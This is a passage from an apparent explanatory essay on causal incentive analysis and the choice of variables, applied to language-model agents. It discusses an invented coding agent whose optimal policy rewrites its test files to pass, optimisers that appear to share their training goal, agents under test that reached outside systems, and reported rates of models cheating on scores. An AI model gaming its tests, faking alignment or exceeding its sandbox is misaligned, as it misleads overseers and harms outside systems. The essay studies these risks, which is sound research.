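Philosophers and computer scientists met this difficulty well before anyone applied causal graphs to AI incentives. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) discusses it for actual causation, the question of which event caused an outcome on a particular occasion. In one of its examples, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter.

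A simple model has three variables, each either 0 or 1: Suzy throws ($ST$), Billy throws ($BT$) and the bottle shatters ($BS$), with

$$BS = \max(ST, BT).$$

Under the definition Halpern and Hitchcock use, a throw is a cause if the shattering depends on it in some suitable contingency, such as the other child not throwing. The two throws play the same role in this model, so both count as causes.

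A more detailed model adds whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle ($SH$) and whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact ($BH$):

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = \min(BT, 1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

The definition also requires that a cause still produce its effect when the variables between them keep the values they actually had. Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle, so $BH$ was 0. If Suzy doesn't throw and $BH$ stays at 0, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. His throw therefore doesn't meet this requirement, and only Suzy's counts as a cause.

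Substituting the first two equations of the detailed model into the third gives $BS = \max(ST, BT)$ again. The two models therefore predict the same result for every experiment in which someone makes the children throw or stops them, but they give different answers about whether Billy's throw was a cause. The detailed model's answer is better here because the model includes the fact that Suzy's rock arrived first. But the coarse graph was more useful for the actor and critic, so an analyst can't rely on a simple rule such as always adding detail.

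Judging incentives and judging which of two events caused an outcome both involve comparing what happened with a hypothetical in which some variables change and others stay the same, though the two judgments are different. In both cases, the list of variables limits which hypotheticals are available.

Researchers who study actual causation acknowledge that they lack a method for choosing variables. In *Causes and Explanations* (2013), Halpern and Judea Pearl write that much depends on choosing the "right" variables, and that they have some heuristics but no general theory for doing so. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) describes the choice of variables as a powerful modelling tool that people can abuse, and notes that a story about causes usually doesn't specify which variables to use.

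Similar questions arise for interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), Woodward originally defined causes relative to a set of variables and later removed this condition from his most general notion of a cause. Whether there is a direct arrow between two variables still depends on the set, since adding an intermediate variable can turn one arrow into two, but whether one affects the other at all does not. This helps incentive analysis somewhat, because it looks for paths of any length, but it doesn't settle which variable is the decision or the utility.

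Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, comes closer to the charge that interventionism gives no reason to prefer one choice of variables to another. She argues that it lacks effective constraints on its variables, and therefore can't show why the broad explanations of biology, psychology or economics are sometimes better than more detailed ones. The analyst of the actor and critic needs this kind of reason to prefer the coarse graph to a more detailed one.

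### Variables that nobody can set

Total cholesterol is a standard example of a poorly chosen variable because it combines LDL and HDL, which have different effects on heart disease. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* cites Spirtes and Scheines (2004) for the point that setting total cholesterol to a given level is ambiguous, and adds that the ambiguity would remain even without random error or hidden common causes.

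To see why, suppose that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so that with invented numbers

$$\text{risk in per cent} = 10 + 0.1 \times (\text{LDL} - \text{HDL}).$$

A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total cholesterol of 180 and a risk of 18 per cent. A doctor could raise the total to 200 by adding 20 to either kind. Raising the LDL increases the risk to 20 per cent, while raising the HDL reduces it to 16 per cent, so do(total = 200) has no single effect on the risk.

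Variables in incentive analysis can have the same defect. Suppose an analyst studying a recommender records users as either calm or agitated. Agitated users may be angry or delighted, and only anger makes them click more. If the test for an instrumental control incentive sets a user's opinions to "agitated", the analyst can't predict the number of clicks without knowing whether the user is angry or delighted.

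The usual remedy in the philosophical literature is to treat a variable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. This criterion excludes total cholesterol without appealing to taste. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2022) shows that ill-defined variables can cause standard causal search methods to make mistakes, and proposes a way of representing the data that could help detect such variables.

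### Whether there is an agent at all

For incentive analysis, the most radical version of the objection is about whether a system contains an agent at all. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that in some cases one plausible set of causal variables indicates that there is an agent and another indicates that there isn't. A model without an agent has no decision and no utility, so an analyst can't use it to ask about incentives.

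They adapt this claim from Kenton and colleagues, whose thermometer models don't quite support it, since all three contain a decision and a utility. But it is easy to construct a case that does. Suppose an experimenter records which way the mouse goes and what footprints it leaves in the frost. The mouse won't change its behaviour when the experimenter changes how footprints form, so the algorithms will find no agent.

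This set of variables seems implausible, however, because it leaves out everything the mouse cares about. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they argue for this philosophically and don't offer a formal proof. They also leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. Their argument therefore gives more support to the claim that there are many frames than to the claim that no frame is better than the others.

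Defenders of the method could hope that coarse-graining can change how many agents a model contains and which variables are decisions, but not whether it contains any agent. The actor-critic system fits this pattern, with two agents in the detailed graph and one in the coarse graph. The footprints example shows that the pattern can hold only if the smaller model keeps something that the agent cares about. Kenton and colleagues caution that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether their method discovers agents.

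Even if the hope is justified, it addresses only the worry that the modeller's choices might determine what counts as an agent. A designer who knows that a recommender is an agent still needs to know whether it has an incentive to change people's opinions.

### Rules for choosing variables

Kenton and colleagues offer four principles for choosing variables:

- They should represent things that matter to the analysis, either because an agent might use them as means of influence or because they are valuable in themselves.
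- It should be clear how to measure and how to set each variable, and the same goes for its mechanism.
- The values of a variable should cover every possible outcome and exclude one another.
- Variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

Total cholesterol breaks the rule about setting a variable. Halpern and Hitchcock give examples of variables that break the other formal rules. Suppose a modeller replaces the two variables for Suzy's and Billy's rocks hitting the bottle with a single variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. The values don't exclude each other, because both rocks could hit, and they don't cover every outcome, because both could miss. In this model, Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause.

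The requirement of logical independence rules out using both "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" as variables, because nobody can intervene to make her say hello loudly without making her say hello. A less obvious example is a train that takes either the left or the right track. Variables for "the train is on the left track" and "the train is on the right track" break the requirement because the train can't be on both. Variables for whether each track is blocked meet the requirement.

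Variables that don't separate events by time can also cause problems. A careless camper will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire in June. With a single variable for whether there is a fire, the camper goes exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he goes. These equations have no solution. If the variable instead has three values (no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June), the equations have a solution, but they also make the absurd prediction that starting a fire in June would make the camper go camping at the beginning of the month. Using separate variables for fires in May and June solves both problems.

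In each of these examples, the poor choice of variables leads to a concrete failure, such as an impossible intervention or a false prediction. This is a good answer to the claim that no set of variables is better than another. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice is partly subjective, but they compare disagreements about it to a court case, where each side has to justify its model and can challenge the other's.

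The rules don't resolve the objection that many sets of variables remain possible. All three thermometer models seem to satisfy the rules, as do both correct graphs of the actor and critic. The principle of including things that matter narrows the choice most, but it is also the least helpful. Under this principle, the analyst must include whatever an agent might use as a means of influence, which is what the analysis was supposed to find out.

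An analyst also has to decide which variables are ordinary and which are mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues describe a diagram by Langlois and Everitt of a system whose actions a human can override. The diagram showed the system's policy as if it were an ordinary decision, with an arrow from the override. A reader could take the arrow to mean that the system observes the override before acting. In the corrected version, the system observes only the state of the world, and its policy responds to the rule for overriding.

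When a system repeats the same task, researchers can derive the mechanism variables from the ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues demonstrate this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. They start with a graph of two rounds, in which the rule for the second choice depends on what happened in the first. They then remove the first round's option and reward, replace the path through them with a direct arrow, and merge the rules of the two rounds. The result is a mechanised graph in which the rule for choosing responds to the rule for rewards. This derivation removes one source of arbitrariness, but someone still had to pick the option and the reward as the variables.

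Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the right set in advance, which is to keep adding variables and see whether the verdict changes. If it keeps switching, a skeptic has good reason to reject any one of the models, but if it settles, there is strong reason to think the model has enough variables. They suspect that new variables affect a verdict about actual causes only if they create new paths, as the extra variables did for Suzy and Billy, but they leave a full mathematical account to future work. For the actor and critic, this check would reveal a problem, because the analyst has a usable result before adding the critic and a test that no longer applies afterward, but it wouldn't show which graph to use.

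### Objective answers within a frame

Another reply is that verdicts depend on the variables but are still objective relative to them. Once people agree on how to measure and set each variable, anyone who runs the same experiment will find the same probabilities. Halpern and Hitchcock similarly say that once the modeller has selected the variables, the world determines which equations are correct.

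This view explains some apparent disagreements. Suppose two teams study whether a recommender agitates its users, and one measures agitation with a survey while the other counts angry comments. The teams may draw different graphs, but both graphs can be right because the teams have studied different variables under the same name.

Another part of the reply is that natural language has the same problem. If someone writes that a recommender manipulates its users, readers may disagree about what "manipulates" covers. A causal graph has the advantage that its author must state how to measure and set each variable.

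This view is a good answer to the objection that variables can be chosen in many ways. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a traffic accident, an engineer might blame the road, an educator poor driver training, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. All three can be right, and each can build a causal model that expresses their explanation. Likewise, the existence of three thermometer models is no reason to distrust any of them.

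But the reply doesn't help a safety analyst choose a frame, and the analyst needs more than a conclusion that is correct within some frame. If analysts conclude that a system has no incentive to influence the reward, readers will take this as a claim about the system itself rather than about a model of it with six particular variables, especially if the conclusion comes with a proof. The people who choose the variables may also overlook whatever the system is exploiting. For example, a recommender could learn to use a pattern in its users' moods that no analyst has thought of, and the analysts' graphs would omit that pattern even though they were correct.

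### When a coarse model can replace a detailed one

A mathematical theory also defines when two models of the same system, one detailed and one coarse, agree about interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues formulated the basic condition in 2017. Beckers and Halpern tightened it in 2019, partly to exclude models that disagree but meet the condition because of a convenient choice of probabilities.

The condition uses two translations. One, $\tau$, turns each detailed state into a coarse state, for example by adding LDL and HDL to get total cholesterol. The other, $\omega$, turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one. The models are consistent if, for every intervention $i$ that the analyst cares about,

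$$\tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{\,do(\omega(i))}.$$

The analyst can intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or summarise the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. Both methods must give the same probabilities.

Total cholesterol fails this condition. Raising LDL to 150 and raising HDL to 70 both translate into do(total = 200), but the first leads to a risk of 20 per cent and the second to 16 per cent, and the coarse model can give only one figure. Total cholesterol would meet the condition for these patients if the only intervention of interest were a drug that changes LDL and leaves HDL at 50, because each total would then correspond to one combination of LDL and HDL. Whether a coarse variable is good enough therefore depends on which interventions people want to use it for.

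This theory partly answers both objections. It gives analysts an objective reason to reject some coarse models, and it makes the variety of acceptable models less worrying, because any model that passes agrees with the detailed one about the interventions it covers. That agreement is nearly enough to ensure that the two models also agree about an incentive on a variable they share. They will if they agree about the utility for every combination of the decision and that variable, and if no hidden random factor affects both the variable and the utility.

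In the Suzy and Billy example, the three-variable model meets the condition for every intervention on the children's throws. It still yields a different verdict on Billy, because that verdict depends on events between the throw and the shattering, which the condition leaves out. An analyst who wants to know about such intermediate steps has to keep them in the model.

Checking the condition requires a detailed model to compare with, and an analyst who has one has already chosen a set of variables. The basic theory is also limited to ordinary causal models, whose nodes aren't marked as decisions or utilities. Kenton and colleagues discussed the bandit example but mostly left how to remove variables from graphs with agents to future work.

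The best reply to this objection may be that the purpose of an analysis limits the choice of variables. If designers want to know whether a recommender will manipulate its users, they have to include the users' opinions, the posts and whatever the system is rewarded for. Whether a set of variables is adequate for that purpose is a matter of fact, which people can test by running experiments or by adding variables to see whether the verdict changes. But the designers must have thought of manipulation beforehand, so causal incentive analysis is much more useful for checking whether a suspected incentive is real than for discovering one that nobody suspected.

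## Why language-model agents leave the variables open

In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, whoever programs the three-square world has to define the variables. The program won't run unless it specifies where the mouse can stand, which moves it can make and when it gets the cheese. The recommender's code also defines a decision and a utility, but it has no variable for people's opinions.

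A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by writing text and calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line. Its task is usually described in a few sentences of English. Researchers who train these agents with reinforcement learning do define states, actions and rewards, but very broadly. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the goal is a description in natural language, the actions are text, and the agent receives a reward only at the end, if it has succeeded. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses $s_t$ for the "full world state" at step $t$. *RAGEN* (2025) instead gives the interaction history as an example of a state, and that history contains only what the agent has seen and done.

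These definitions are good enough for training, which needs only sample episodes and a score for each. Incentive analysis requires spelling out what $s_t$ contains, because the analyst is looking for the parts of the world that lie between the system's choice and its reward.

### Choosing the decision

The single-decision analysis fits one common kind of training quite well. When developers tune a chatbot on human preferences, the model sees one prompt, writes one response and gets one score, so the response can be the decision. Everitt and colleagues' formal definition requires each variable to have a finite number of values. A response meets this condition, but the number is huge. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token response has $100{,}000^{500} = 10^{2500}$ possible values.

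Agents are harder to fit into the analysis because they act many times. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a typical episode runs from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

If each token is a decision, the diagram needs tens of thousands of decision nodes or more, and most of them mean little on their own. The token "delete" has no effect on any file unless later tokens complete the command. Tool calls are a more natural choice, since they act on something outside the model. But a diagram with only tool calls leaves out the agent's messages, and an agent could get more access to a computer by persuading its user to grant it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues define text as output that doesn't directly alter the external state, but a message can alter that state indirectly,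 through the person who reads it. They also allow one action to consist of a sequence of smaller ones, so even a tool call has no fixed size.

An analyst who picks one of these units then has dozens or even thousands of linked decisions, but the test was proved for a single decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) covered single decisions and announced a second part on multiple actions and agents. Everitt and colleagues have since found a complete graphical test for value of information with several decisions, provided the agent remembers enough of what it knew and did earlier, but they still list the wider extension as future work.

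An analyst can study one decision and assume that the system makes all the others by fixed rules. Everitt and colleagues object that policies adapt. They add that an instrumental control incentive is defined by a hypothetical change to the environment, and the other policies might well respond to that change. The assumption fits language models especially poorly because the same weights produce every token, so training that improves the choice at turn 3 also changes the rule for turn 40.

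Training often doesn't distinguish between turns. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes a "granularity mismatch" in which the agent gets one score for the whole episode but the training algorithm has to update every token. GRPO, a standard algorithm, gives every token in the episode the same credit. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Many newer methods try to divide the credit more finely, but they differ on whether to assign it to tokens, longer segments or turns, so they don't settle which unit an analyst should use.

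Treating the whole policy as the decision fits the training process, which selects a policy, but the analysis then doesn't identify incentives at any particular step. A developer who wants to know which tool calls need human approval would learn only that the policy as a whole may have an incentive to change some file.

### Choosing the utility

Developers train a language model in several stages, each with its own measure of success, and users then give it their own goals. The choice among these measures and goals matters a great deal because the path test can give a different list of incentives for each.

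| Candidate utility | Where it applies | What may lie between the system's choice and the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | Training on existing text | Only the prediction itself |
| Reward model's score | Training on human preferences | Whatever the reward model reads, usually just the response |
| Test result | Training on coding tasks | The code, the test files and the machine that runs them |
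| Goal in the prompt | Use after training | Anything that could help bring the goal about |

The next-token loss measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of an already written text. The prediction can't change that text, so no path leads from it through the outside world to the loss. The test therefore rules out any incentive to influence readers or anything else beyond the prediction. This result is firm, but it covers only this stage of training.

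A reward model is a second network that developers train to predict which responses people will prefer. If its only input is the response, no path to its score passes through the user's opinions, and the test rules out an incentive to change them. But this result has the same weakness as the one for the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. If the people who supplied the preferences liked flattery, the reward model will score flattery highly, and the language model will learn to flatter.

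Test results raise a smaller difficulty because utility nodes in a causal influence diagram have no outgoing arrows, but coding agents usually run the tests, read the output and try again. The analyst has to separate those trial runs from the final run that earns the reward. The trial runs are chance variables, and the agent may have reasons to influence them too.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* formally models the goal in the prompt as an input, although most users would name that goal as the agent's utility. The agent receives the goal at the start, along with its first observation, and a separate reward model evaluates success. In a diagram of training, the goal's text is therefore something the agent observes. It describes the agent's own utility only if the trained model has adopted the goals in its prompts.

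### Listing everything the agent can reach

The remaining variables lie between decision and utility. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why these are easy to list for some agents and not for others. They describe Alexei, who plays a video game that he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the game works like a function from button presses to pictures. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined channels for input and output, she is too small to hold a full model of her surroundings, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

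The mouse in its simulator resembles Alexei. A coding agent is somewhere in between. Its formal interface is text in and text out, but a command line at the other end can reach a great deal. The agent may be able to change the files it will read later, the program that scores it, and notes that will steer its behaviour the next day. An analyst could include any of these as variables, though the task description is unlikely to mention them.

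It would be convenient if the transcript of an episode served as the list, since it records every message and tool call. Zhang proves that it may not be enough. His proof is abstract, but a build server (a machine that compiles and tests code) can illustrate it. The server's cache is out of date half the time. The agent clears the cache exactly when it is out of date, and every build succeeds. If the transcript records the agent's action but not the state of the cache, two quite different situations produce the same transcripts:

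- Clearing is necessary when the cache is out of date and harmless otherwise. On average it raises the success rate by one half.
- Clearing is unnecessary when the cache is out of date and breaks the build otherwise. On average it lowers the success rate by one half.

However many such transcripts an analyst has, they cannot even tell whether clearing the cache helps or hurts. The analyst has to know that the cache matters and record it as a variable.

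### Changing one thing at a time

Even a variable on the list may be hard to set. In the mouse's world, an experimenter can move the cheese and leave the ice alone. For a language-model agent, many of the variables an experimenter would like to set exist only as text, and changing one sentence can change several of them at once.

Suppose an experimenter tests whether permission affects a coding agent's behavior by adding "Do not edit the test files" to its prompt. The sentence withdraws permission, but it also reminds the agent that test files exist and can be edited, and it may suggest that someone will check. If the agent behaves differently, the experimenter can't tell which of these caused the change. Another sentence that withdraws permission might have a different effect, so do(permission = no) is ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol without specifying which kind.

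*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for how readily agents take instrumentally useful shortcuts, addresses this by using the prompt to state the task and placing most of the incentive in the agent's workspace, in the form of policy documents, logs, deadlines and blocked routes. Two of the benchmark's variants permit the shortcut, but it is useful in only one of them, so permission can't explain a difference in behavior between the two. This improves on rewording the prompt, but the workspace still consists largely of text, and a note in a log can carry more than one hint, just as a prompt can.

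The experimenter also has to hold everything else fixed, which is not simple when rerunning an episode from the middle. Zhang distinguishes between giving the model the same text again, restoring its exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment. Only the last brings back a file that the agent has deleted. He recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much the results vary before attributing any change to an intervention.

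### One coding agent, three graphs

An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. A coding agent receives a bug report and submits a patch, a set of changes to a project's files. It gets a reward of 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they fail. For simplicity, the patch is the only decision.

In graph A, the analyst draws patch → code correctness → tests pass. Correctness means the program does what its specification requires. Someone could set correctness separately from the patch by repairing or breaking the code just before the tests run. The path test permits an incentive on correctness, which is what the designers want.

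A patch can change any file in the project, including the one that contains the tests. In graph B, the analyst accounts for this by adding the content of the test file as a variable, with an arrow from the patch and an arrow to the test result. The path test now also permits an incentive on the test file.

Some numbers show whether these incentives are really there. Let $C$ be 1 if the code is correct, let $F$ be 1 if the test file accepts any code at all, and let $T$ be 1 if the tests pass, so that

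$$T = \max(C, F).$$

An honest fix leaves the tests alone and produces correct code 60 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.6. A patch that leaves the bug in place but replaces the tests with ones that always pass gets a reward of 1, so the optimal policy is to replace the tests. Under that policy, if the test file alone were changed to what it would have been under the honest fix, the reward would fall from 1 to 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the test file. If correctness alone were changed in the same way, the reward would stay at 1 because the tests would still pass. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on correctness, which is the incentive the designers wanted.

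Making the test file read-only restores the agent's incentive to influence whether the code is correct. The best policy is then to fix the code honestly, and the average reward falls from 0.6 to 0 if the code's correctness is set to what it would have been under an empty patch.

A graph can leave out the test file and still be true. If the analyst removes the file from graph B properly, an arrow runs directly from the patch to the test result. Graph A with that arrow yields no verdict on the test file, and its other verdicts agree with graph B's. Graph A as first drawn is false because it lacks the arrow. It implies that two patches that leave the code equally correct have the same chance of passing, and an experimenter could refute this with a patch that changes only the tests.

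The direct arrow also shows that a patch can pass the tests by some means other than correct code, but it doesn't identify the means. The arrow would look the same whether the agent wrote code that recognises the exact test inputs or altered the program that runs the tests.

In graph C, the developers reward the agent when a human reviewer approves the patch. The analyst keeps the variables of graph B and adds the reviewer's belief about the patch. This belief depends on the patch and the test result, and it determines approval.

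| Variable | Graph A with the direct arrow | Graph B | Graph C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Content of the test file | Not in the graph | Possible | Possible |
| Test result | Possible, as the utility | Possible, as the utility | Possible, as a means |
| Reviewer's belief | Not in the graph | Not in the graph | Possible |
| Reviewer's approval | Not in the graph | Not in the graph | Possible, as the utility |

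Graphs B and C would give different verdicts even if they had the same variables, because their utilities differ. If the analyst adds the reviewer's belief to graph B but keeps the test result as the utility, no path runs from the belief to the utility. The graphical test therefore rules out an incentive to influence the belief, while graph C permits one. Each verdict is correct for its own utility. If the developers reward both passing tests and approval, the formal definition adds the two utilities together, and a path to either is enough to make an incentive possible.

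### The training process and the trained model

Developers know what they rewarded, but that only settles which of these graphs describes the training process. Most people are more worried about the model that training produces.

Kenton and colleagues require an agent to adapt when its actions have different effects. In their example, an installed thermostat isn't an agent because it won't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. Designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a reinforcement-learning process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

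This probably does not hold for language models, whose behaviour can adapt while their weights stay fixed. If a user tells a coding agent that the usual clean-up command now erases the project's database, a capable agent will probably stop using the command, without any retraining. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people would usually adapt if someone told them that the effects of their actions had changed, and they remark that natural language makes telling them easy. A model that reads and follows the same warning seems to qualify for the same reason.

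Their bandit example supports the same conclusion. A bandit algorithm is also a fixed program, and only its record of past choices and rewards changes between rounds, yet its rule for choosing still responds to the rule for rewards. A frozen language model that plays many rounds within one long conversation is similar, with its weights as the program and the conversation as the record. It should therefore count as an agent to the extent that it adapts.

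That extent may be limited, since a model might believe a false warning, adapt to some changes but not others, or lose what it has learned when the conversation ends. Adaptation within a conversation also makes it harder to separate a variable from its mechanism. The mouse can't adapt to a change made in a single episode, but a language model may notice the change and respond before the episode ends. The analyst then has to decide whether what the model learned belongs to its observations or its policy, and the definition of an agent doesn't settle this.

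The choice of agent also affects the utility. If the agent is the training process, its utility is the reward that the developers chose. If the agent is the model as it adapts within a conversation, its utility is whatever goal the adaptation serves. This might be the goal in the prompt, but experimenters would have to test that by changing the consequences of the model's actions and watching how it responds.

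### What training rewarded and what the model pursues

A trained network may not pursue what its training rewarded. Suppose the developers of the coding agent kept the test files read-only throughout training. A model that aims for correct code, one that aims to pass tests and one that aims to satisfy whoever reads the patch could all have earned about the same reward. The difference would appear only later, for example when a user runs the agent on a project where it can edit the test files. The developers could not tell from a correct graph of the training set-up which of these models they had.

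Demski and Garrabrant give a general reason to expect such gaps. Developers who search a large space of possible systems may find one that is itself an optimiser, whose goal may differ from that of the search. Demski and Garrabrant add that such a system has an instrumental incentive to appear to share the search's goal. If so, good behaviour during training is weak evidence of the system's actual goal.

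*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a related distinction between intentions and incentives. An intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. The paper proves that the two have the same graphical criteria, so an analyst who knows the agent's true utility can rule out the intention whenever the graph rules out the incentive. This doesn't help when the utility node shows what the developers rewarded but the model has learned a different objective.

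The objection limits what incentive analysis can establish about a finished model, but the analysis is still useful. Everitt and colleagues claim only that incentives capture some of the main forces on an agent's behaviour. The other forces they name include computing limits, the learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment. If a training set-up rewards an agent for rewriting its tests, that fault is worth fixing whether or not a particular model has learned to exploit it.

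### Variables that nobody listed

The test file was an easy variable to add because it was in the project where the agent was working. Recent events suggest that a list of variables based on the task can be much too short. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and an Anthropic disclosure that Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 both described agents under test that had affected outside systems their evaluators had not meant to include.

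An analyst who drew a graph of either evaluation beforehand would probably have included the task, the tools and the scoring, but not other organisations' computers. If the analyst had suspected a route through those computers, they could have represented it with a direct arrow and kept the graph accurate. Otherwise they would have drawn no arrow, and the graph would have been false, like graph A in its first form. The incidents show that the arrows belonged in the graphs, but they don't by themselves establish that the agents had an instrumental control incentive on those computers, since an agent can also affect something as a side effect.

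An analyst could add a catch-all variable for everything else the agent can reach. If that variable may also affect the reward, the path test will permit an incentive on it, which is accurate but of little use to a designer. To rule the incentive out, the analyst would have to be confident either that the agent's actions can't reach those other systems or that those systems can't affect the reward. That confidence has to come from the security of the test environment and the scoring, not from the task description. In both of these cases, the evaluators were mistaken about what their agents could reach.

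## The view that tools and evaluation habits are to blame

Unknown arrows and an open choice of variables might matter less if drawing a graph were quick and easy. An analyst could start with a rough graph, test a few arrows, add a forgotten variable and rerun the analysis. On the practical view, few people do this partly because they lack good software for it. AI developers can also already study a new model's behavior with existing tests that are easy to run and report, whereas an incentive analysis requires them to draw a graph first.

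### What PyCID does

The method does have its own software, a free library for the Python programming language. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, presented it as a way to test research ideas and explore applications. The user types in a list of arrows and names the decision and utility nodes, and the library treats every other node as a chance variable. Graph B for the coding agent, in which a patch can change both the code and the test file, takes a few lines:

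```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("patch", "correct"), ("patch", "test_file"),
     ("correct", "passes"), ("test_file", "passes")],
    decisions=["patch"],
    utilities=["passes"],
)
pycid.admits_ici_list(cid, "patch")
```

The last line runs the path test. Its output includes the code's correctness and the content of the test file, as in the earlier table.

To get numbers, the user must also enter the options for the decision and a rule for every other variable, such as $T = \max(C, F)$ for the test result. PyCID can then find the best policy, its expected utility and the effect of an intervention. It can calculate how much the system would gain from observing a variable, but it has no equivalent measure for an instrumental control incentive. Fox and colleagues listed that measure as a likely extension, along with incentive tests for several decisions or agents. A request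 for the measure had been open for more than two years in Ecosyste.ms' *causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests*, an undated copy of the project's to-do list.

PyCID turns each rule into a table of probabilities. This works for a patch with two or three options, but no computer could store a table covering all $10^{2500}$ possible responses of a language model. The user would first have to sort the responses into a few kinds, which is another choice of variables.

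None of the library's listed features builds a graph from a codebase, a training configuration or transcripts of an agent's work. A user who doesn't want to type in a graph can load a ready-made example or generate a random one. Fox and colleagues suggest using random graphs to find counterexamples to conjectures.

Development of *PyCID*, the Causal Incentives project's Python package, seems to have stopped. Version 0.8.2, released in September 2023, was still the newest version on PyPI, the main Python package index, in late 2026. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded the last change to the code on the day of that release. In August 2025 an automated check gave *PyCID* 0 out of 10 for maintenance because it found no code changes or activity on reported problems in the previous 90 days.

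Causal software in general is better maintained. PyCID builds on a broader library, pgmpy, and PyPI (2026) lists a pgmpy release from April 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *pgmpy* page lists 151 contributors and includes causal discovery among the library's subjects.

### Whether newer software changes this

The closest recent work is *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, which comes with the software project scikit-agent. Its models can repeat over time, which suits agents that act many times, and can limit what an agent may choose. A modeller can also leave some inputs open and later connect them to another model.

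One of the paper's examples is a consumer who lives for two periods and decides how much to spend in each. Only the consumer's savings link the two periods, so the modeller can solve the second period for any amount of savings, then use that solution to find the best choice in the first. For AI agents, a modeller might be able to model a test runner or a file system once and reuse it in many analyses, which would reduce the work per graph.

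However, the modeller still has to write down the variables and the equations that connect them. The paper defers multi-agent models and efficient algorithms for fitting the models to data. Its intended uses are mainly in economics and the design of computing systems, so it doesn't supply the missing graph for a language-model agent.

A person can apply the path test by following the arrows by hand in any of the graphs discussed so far, and a general graph library can apply it to much larger ones. PyCID's neglect is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of applications. The practical view is stronger as a claim about software that nobody has built, such as a program that reads a training configuration and drafts a graph for an analyst to correct.

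### Why developers test behaviour instead

Behavioural evaluation, which means running a trained model on tasks, doesn't require a model of the environment, because the environment supplies the effects of each action. If a coding agent deletes a file, testers can see that the file is gone without first drawing an arrow from the command to the file in a causal diagram.

An evaluation usually produces a number, which makes models easy to compare. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan on how often models tried to raise their score without doing the assigned task. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A graphical analysis gives only a yes or no, and two models trained the same way would get the same answer even if one cheated much more often.

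Developers can also rerun the tests on each new model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks that the company tracks across model generations to see whether known problems have returned. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 and three other models on an automated behavioural audit, and called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on that audit.

These are good reasons, so "habit" is a slightly unfair word for the preference. The two methods also examine different things. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes auditing a fixed model from evaluating a training procedure, and applies its incentive concepts to the procedure. A company deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know about that particular model.

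System cards, which developers publish about new models, show what kind of evidence the developers rely on. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, whether it cheats when given a planted opportunity, and whether it deceives users, for example when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also simulated the model's use inside the company to forecast misbehaviour, and the chapter includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. None of the chapter's headings mentions a causal or incentive analysis of the training set-up.

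Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise compares the model with earlier ones. In tests without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often of the models Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

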